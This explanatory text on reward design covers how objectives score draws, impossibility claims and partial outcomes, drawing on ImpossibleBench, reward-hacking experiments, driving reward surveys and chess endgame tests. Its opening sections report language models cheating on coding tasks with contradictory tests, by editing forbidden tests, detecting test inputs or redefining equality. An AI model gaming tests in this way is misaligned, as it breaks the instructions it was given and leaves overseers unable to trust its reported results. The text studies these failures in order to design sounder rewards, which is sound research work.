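Sometimes the task itself is flawed. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) takes programming tasks from two existing benchmarks and changes the tests to contradict the written instructions. In one task, the model must write a function that counts certain integers. The correct count for one input is 2, but the altered test requires 3. A program can pass only by violating the instructions, so the pass rate measures how often a model cheats.

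The models cheated in several ways. Some edited the tests, which the instructions forbade. Others wrote code that recognised the test input, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison succeeded. On the harder set, drawn from real software projects, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks with one altered value and 54% of tasks with two contradictory tests.

The instructions already told the models to stop and explain if they found a faulty test. But a failed submission brought only feedback and another turn, so stopping didn't end the run. Zhong and colleagues then let the models end the run immediately by submitting a set phrase that asked for human help. On the tasks with contradictory tests, cheating fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, another OpenAI model. It fell much less for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found a similar difference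 between developers' models when they let models skip impossible tasks.

Prompt wording can matter as much as giving the model a way to exit the task. On the simpler set of tasks, replacing a loose prompt with a strict one cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%, but o3 still cheated on 33% of tasks under the strict prompt. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating, but it also worsened results on the original, solvable tasks.

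*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a much larger set of experiments on ImpossibleBench problems, with 20,111 agents from six leading models. Every agent could write ABORT and explain why the task was impossible, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of having that option. Agents also counted as honest if they submitted a correct program and let it fail the faulty test. An ordinary benchmark would score that program as a failure.

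### Checking a claim of impossibility

If the reward for declaring a task impossible is too high, an agent can score better by giving up than by trying. Suppose a coding agent succeeds at 60% of its tasks and receives 1 for each success, 0 for each failure and 0.7 for declaring a task impossible. It averages 0.6 if it attempts every task and 0.7 if it declares every task impossible. If the designer instead gives 1 for a true declaration and 0 for a false one, and 5% of the tasks are impossible, declaring every task impossible averages 0.05.

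Bottman and Oblomkov built a check for logic puzzles in which the model must say whether a goal follows from given facts and rules. In a small example, the facts are p1 and p2. One rule derives p3 from p1 and p2 together, and another derives p4 from p6. The goal, p4, cannot be derived. The model can prove this by listing everything that can be derived: p1, p2 and p3. A short program then confirms that the rules add nothing to the list and that p4 is not on it.

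When Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded only verdicts with a valid proof, the models correctly recognised 90–99.5% of the impossible puzzles throughout training. The researchers then added a smaller, guaranteed reward for claiming without proof that the goal could be derived. One model's proofs of impossibility passed the check 66% of the time, so the reward for a valid proof had to be about 1.5 times the guaranteed reward before attempting such a proof earned more on average. When the ratio was well below that level, training eliminated the honest answer that a puzzle was impossible.

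Too large a reward caused the opposite error. In a programming version of the experiment, two models had to either call a program correct or report a bug with an input that exposed it. When the average reward for trying to expose a real bug was twice the reward for answering "correct", the models still recognised 79% and 78% of correct programs after 100 training steps, about as many as before training. When it was three times as large, they recognised only 45% and 52% and called most of the other correct programs buggy.

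A false bug report earned nothing, because no input can expose a bug in a correct program. The models made false reports anyway, because the reward for finding real bugs made them more likely to report a bug in any program. Checking each report is therefore not enough to prevent false ones if the reward for a true report is too large.

Outcomes between success and failure are harder to verify in language-model tasks than in games. A chess program can recognise stalemate from the board, and each player gets half a point whether or not one of them could have won earlier. A model's claim that a task is impossible deserves credit only if it is true, and for most practical tasks no short program can check that. "I don't know" is even harder to check because it is about the model's knowledge rather than the task. The designer has to rely on the penalty for wrong answers to make honesty worthwhile.

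Language tasks also have more than three outcomes. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that right, wrong and "I don't know" leave out how serious an error is and the many ways of being partly certain. For example, a model asked for Kalai's birthday, which is in the autumn, might answer "sometime in autumn". That answer is true and perhaps useful, so a designer could give it part of the credit for the exact date. Parris (2026), in *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity*, proposes a separate reward for disclosing uncertainty. The proposal is untested, and Parris warns that it could encourage excessive hedging.

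When a model reports that a task is impossible, the designer can base the reward on the evidence it gives. A report with a valid proof can earn as much as a completed task, because it is the right answer. An unproved report should earn no more than "I don't know", or the model will have an incentive to call a task impossible whenever it gets stuck. If a check shows that the task was possible, the report should be scored like any other wrong answer.

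## Testing whether the objective treats draws as intended

A designer can find some faults in an objective before training by calculating the reward it gives for particular games. Other faults appear only in the trained agent's play. The draw rate is a poor guide to these, because a sound agent can draw as often as one trained on a faulty objective.

### Ranking the endings before training

The designer should first rank the possible endings without looking at the rewards, then calculate the return for each and compare the two orderings. The list should include awkward cases, such as a draw with an extra queen, a win that takes 200 moves and a game that reaches the move limit.

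Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, reduce this comparison to one number, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. It looks at every pair of outcomes. P is the number of pairs that the designer and the returns put in the same order, and Q the number they put in opposite orders. X counts pairs that are tied only in the returns, and Y counts pairs that are tied only in the designer's ranking. The coefficient is

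(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

It equals 1 when the two rankings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other.

Suppose the designer ranks a win first and a loss last, and considers a draw with level material as good as a draw with an extra queen. The table compares three objectives against that ranking. The last one includes the mistake from the section on material, where the agent keeps a shaping reward of 0.45 for a queen still on the board at the end of the game.

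| Objective | Win | Level draw | Draw, queen ahead | Loss | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1, 0, −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1.00 |
| Wins only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.77 |
| +1, 0, −1, final potential left in | 1 | 0 | 0.45 | −1 | 0.91 |

Any draw value between 0 and 1 would also get a perfect score here, since it puts the endings in the right order. To catch a wrong draw value, the list must include gambles, which the coefficient allows. For example, if the designer prefers a certain draw to a 40% chance of winning and a 60% chance of losing, an objective with a draw value of ⅓ ranks that pair in the wrong order.

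Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 people who work with reinforcement learning. Their success rate at picking reward functions that train good agents rose by 41% when they could see the coefficient. The group was small, and participants chose between reward functions rather than writing their own.

### Gambles and self-driving cars

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) demonstrate these checks on reward functions from 19 research papers. They consider three drives, in which the car reaches its destination, stays parked, or crashes halfway. Almost anyone would rank the drives in that order, from best to worst. But of the nine reward functions whose returns they could estimate, seven gave the crash more reward than staying parked.

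A reward for progress can easily make crashing score higher than staying parked. If a car gets 1 point per kilometre and loses 3 for a crash, it scores 2 points by crashing after 5 kilometres and none by staying parked.

Knox and colleagues then calculated the success rate at which driving and staying parked score equally under each reward function, using the formula for the indifference probability with the parked car in place of the draw. For example, a reward function might give 10 points for completing a 10-kilometre trip, −50 for crashing halfway and 0 for staying parked. It ranks the outcomes correctly, but driving and staying parked score equally at a success rate of 50/60, or five successful trips for every crash. Counting the half-finished trip, that is one crash every 55 kilometres. A car only slightly safer than this would score better than a parked one.

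None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than Knox and colleagues' estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. One of the nine was for a racing video game, where real safety standards don't apply. The papers are also several years old and describe research projects, so the result doesn't show what reward functions car makers use now.

One objection is that a realistic penalty for crashing might teach an inexperienced agent never to drive. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves.

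For a board game, the designer should calculate the indifference probability from the returns of complete games, because discounts and move penalties can shift it away from the intended draw value.

The same survey found shaping rewards in at least 13 of the 19 papers, such as a bonus for staying near the centre of the lane. Knox and colleagues studied eight of those papers closely, and none separated the shaping from the reward for the task. They also asked researchers how they had chosen their reward values, and all eight groups that answered had adjusted the reward until the agent behaved well. A reward chosen this way may suit only the algorithm and training time used while adjusting it. A designer who changes the draw value until the draw rate looks right runs the same risk.

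### Playing from positions with a known result

After training, the designer can start the agent in chess positions whose correct result is in an endgame tablebase, then measure how often it wins won positions, holds drawn ones and saves lost ones.

Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection*, tested Leela on about 20.7 million positions with three or four pieces. They counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. Apart from trivial endings, they used every won or drawn position in which at least one legal move would be a mistake. They tested an early network and a much stronger later one, each with and without search. The table shows their combined results for nine kinds of endgame.

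| Network | Mistakes without search | Mistakes with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2,062,448 (10.0%) | 171,949 (0.83%) |
| Strong | 47,586 (0.23%) | 714 (0.003%) |

Human players do worse. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) applies the same definition of a mistake to human games and notes that even the best players make a significant number of mistakes in such positions.

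The designer should measure error rates separately for won and drawn positions, because an average can hide a weakness in one of them. In queen-against-rook endgames, only 3.4% of the positions are draws. Without search, the strong network made mistakes in 2% of those draws and 0.15% of the wins. With 1,600 simulations, its error rate in the draws fell to about 0.001%. In many of the other endgames, it handled draws better than wins.

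More search can help show whether a mistake comes from the objective. In one position, a pawn move wins and a king move only draws. Without search, Leela's strong network preferred the pawn move, but with up to 1,600 simulations Leela played the king move because it overrated the resulting position. From 2,700 simulations on, it chose the pawn move again. The mistake therefore came from Leela's estimates, not from the value assigned to a draw. If the objective itself rewards the draw more than the win, deeper search will usually make the agent more likely to choose the draw.

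Testing single moves can miss an agent that never finishes a won game. The agent could keep a winning position without making progress, and make no mistake until the very end, when the game is drawn by the fifty-move rule. The designer therefore needs to play the games out. Haque and colleagues leave the question of how often agents draw won games this way to future work.

The results of test games depend on the defender. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) describes hand-designed networks that play simple endgames. With a king and rook against a king, one network could mate against every defence from only 8.7% of positions, but it mated one search program from 61.8%. A tablebase is therefore the best defender for testing whether an agent can win.

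To test the agent in lost positions, the designer needs an opponent that sometimes makes mistakes. A tablebase won't work because it never gives away a win. The designer also needs a second defender to compare with the agent. If the second defender saves 30% of the positions and the agent saves 5%, the agent may have learned that a draw is worth little more than a loss.

For positions with too many pieces for a tablebase, *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) compares an engine's evaluations of positions that must have the same value. For example, if neither side can castle, swapping the board's left and right sides doesn't change the result. The paper found cases where Leela's evaluations differed. This method can find errors without knowing the correct value, but it misses errors that an engine makes equally in both positions.

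### Breaking draws down by cause

The designer should also record how each draw came about and who was ahead. Human games provide a rough comparison. *UniMaia* (2026) reports that in a large batch of games from the website Lichess in October 2022, about 1.3% ended in threefold repetition, 0.8% in stalemate, 0.7% because neither side had enough pieces to give mate, and 0.02% under the fifty-move rule. The following month, Lichess began claiming threefold repetitions automatically by default, so a fair comparison needs the same rules for claiming draws.

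The cause of a draw is not enough to identify a faulty objective. In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) had language models play chess against one another and included a player that chose legal moves at random. The random player drew 126 of its 284 games, 90 of them at the move limit. It has no objective, so draws at the limit can come from weak play alone. The language models often drew by repetition because their input lacked the recent moves, and they did so less often once Liu and colleagues showed them the last ten.

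In an invented example, two agents each play 1,000 games against the same opponents, and each wins 350, draws 400 and loses 250. An independent engine evaluates which side was ahead shortly before each draw.

| How the game was drawn | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Stalemate or too few pieces, level position | 210 | 60 |
| Repetition, level position | 130 | 40 |
| Repetition, agent losing | 40 | 20 |
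| Repetition, agent winning | 10 | 150 |
| Move limit, level position | 10 | 20 |
| Move limit, agent winning | 0 | 110 |

Both agents scored 55%, with a draw counted as half a win. If each had won the games it drew while ahead, Agent A would have scored 55.5% and Agent B 68%.

Agent A's draws are what a draw value of ½ should produce. It mostly draws when neither side is ahead, and it repeats moves to escape from lost positions. A real network, trained under the normal rules, shows a similar pattern. Qi (2026), in *Asymmetric reformulation of draw rules in chess*, looked at about 10,000 positions in which this network repeated moves. Its evaluations averaged 5 centipawns in White's favour, with a standard deviation of 14, so it was repeating in positions it evaluated as level.

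Agent B repeats positions when it should win, which a chess player never has to do. Seven (2026) proves in *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* that a player who can force a win can do so without any position occurring twice from then on.

The proof uses the count of moves since the last capture or pawn move. For each winning position, let H be the highest count at which the player can still force a win. Suppose the player follows a line that would win even from that highest count. A move that is neither a capture nor a pawn move raises the count from H to H + 1, and the new position is still winning, so its own highest count must be at least H + 1. A sequence of moves that returns to an earlier position can't include a capture or a pawn move, because neither can be undone. H would therefore have to rise on every move in the sequence and yet end at its starting value, which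 is impossible.

The next table lists what to look for when a pattern like Agent B's appears.

| Pattern | Possible fault in the objective | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats moves while winning | Draw value too high; discount or move penalty makes a quick draw worth more than a slow win; final potential rewards keeping material | Agent can't see the repetition count; wrong estimates |
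| Reaches the move limit while winning | Reward on every move for being ahead; final potential left in at the limit | Agent can't see the move count; can't give mate |
| Rarely saves lost positions | Draw value close to 0 | Opponent makes too few mistakes |
| Draws level games after a few moves | Move penalty that both players can avoid | Too few different openings |

### Changing one part of the objective

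To choose between these explanations, the designer can edit the bad behaviour out of one of Agent B's games, changing as little else as possible, and compare the returns. Knox and colleagues recommend this way of looking for loopholes. Suppose Agent B repeated moves for a draw when it could have forced mate in 80 moves. With a discount of 0.99 and a draw worth ½, the draw returns 0.50 and the win 0.45, so the draw is the better choice under this objective.

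If the agent predicts wins, draws and losses separately, the designer can also replay its games with a different draw value. In a winning position, the agent should play the same way whether a draw is worth 0.3 or 0.5, because a win is worth 1. If Agent B stops repeating moves in such positions at 0.3, it must have valued them at less than 0.5, because of a discount, a move penalty or too low an estimate of its chances. If it still repeats moves with a draw value of 0, the draw value is not the cause.

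In level positions, by contrast, a lower draw value should make the agent take more risks, so some draws will become wins and others losses. If the results change a lot, many of the agent's choices were between options it valued almost equally, and the designer should choose the exact draw value more carefully.

A small change is harder to interpret because the network's move suggestions still come from training with the old draw value, so the full response can be seen only after retraining.

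Rescoring old games can't replace either test. Qi studied a proposed rule under which White loses if it completes a threefold repetition. In one run, Stockfish played under the normal rules, and Qi then rescored White's repetitions as losses. In another, Stockfish could not complete a repetition as White. The draw rate fell in both, but in the second run White sometimes won more games than under the normal rules, because it had to look for other moves. Rescoring can't show this because it only turns draws into losses for White. But banning a move is a stronger change than lowering its value, so even the second run doesn't show how an agent would respond to a new draw value.

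The designer should count results rather than judge by watching a few games. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* examines a chess variant in which stalemate counts as a win. More than a third of the decisive games in that variant ended in stalemate, although the paper describes the games as "almost indistinguishable" from ordinary chess at first glance.

The designer can test whether shaping rewards changed the goal by retraining without them. Shaping with a final potential of 0 leaves the best policy unchanged, so two fully trained agents, one with shaping and one without, should draw for similar reasons. If removing the shaping cuts Agent B's draws in won positions from 260 to 20, the shaping was probably rewarding something other than the result. The designer should also train several agents on each objective, because two runs with the same rewards can differ by chance. An agent without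 shaping may also need longer training, and a designer who compares the agents too early could mistake slow learning for a different goal.

### A robot that hides the dirt

In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) built a small test in which both the proxy and the true objective are known. A robot moves around a five-by-five grid with four patches of dirt and a bin. It can carry patches to the bin one at a time or cover dirt with a rug. The robot's reward depends on a sensor's count of the squares that don't look dirty, while the true score counts only dirt that reaches the bin.

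The robot can get a good sensor reading without cleaning, either by covering the dirt or by picking it up and carrying it until the episode ends. After 500 training episodes, the robot reached a sensor reading of 23 out of 24. It had covered two patches and put nothing in the bin.

Osei then subtracted 2 points whenever the robot covered dirt or finished an episode still carrying some. Covering a patch raised the sensor reading by only 1, so it now lost a point overall. Like the two chess agents, the original and retrained robots scored the same but behaved differently. Both reached 23 on the sensor, but the retrained robot covered nothing and put two of the four patches in the bin.

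In this grid, the penalty covers the whole gap between the proxy and the true objective. Every patch that stops looking dirty has been delivered, covered or abandoned, so

rise in the sensor reading = patches delivered + patches covered or abandoned

Osei points out that a strict limit on covering and abandoning would guarantee a minimum true score for any given rise in the reading. The experiment used a penalty instead of a limit, so it doesn't test that guarantee.

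Some of the reported results conflict. Osei writes that the retrained robot no longer abandoned dirt, but the paper's count for its final run includes one penalised event and no covering, so the robot must have ended the run holding a patch. The count for the first robot also gives a rise of 2, but the reading should have started at 20 and it ended at 23, a rise of 3. A patch the robot picked up but never delivered would explain the difference.

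The penalty may not explain all of the improvement. The second robot trained for 800 episodes, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the true score fell back towards that of the first robot. This suggests that the penalty removed the reward for hiding dirt, while the robot learned what to do instead from the demonstrations. Osei used a single layout and reports one final run for each robot, so the result may not hold elsewhere.

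A designer can build a similar test for draws by adding a known flaw to a copy of the game, such as the tic-tac-toe bug that records an illegal move as a draw. If an agent learns to use the flaw and the designer's checks don't detect it, the checks need improving before anyone relies on them.

### Faults that testing can miss

All these checks depend on someone thinking of the right case. A designer who hasn't imagined an illegal move ending in a draw won't put it on the list of endings to rank. Ordinary test games probably wouldn't have revealed KataGo's weakness to the ring attack either, because ordinary opponents don't play that way.

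The designer's ranking can also be wrong. For example, a chess club may want an agent that plays interesting games for beginners, while the designer prefers safe draws. An objective that matches the designer's preference will pass every check, but the club will be disappointed with the agent.

Even a correct ranking and a long series of games can't determine the draw value exactly. In the earlier choice between a safe line and a sharp one, the agent plays the sharp line whether a draw is worth 0.45 or 0.40. If every test position is like that one, the two objectives produce identical games, but they might still lead to different moves against a new opponent. The designer should therefore include positions where the intended draw value and the nearest plausible alternatives lead to different moves.
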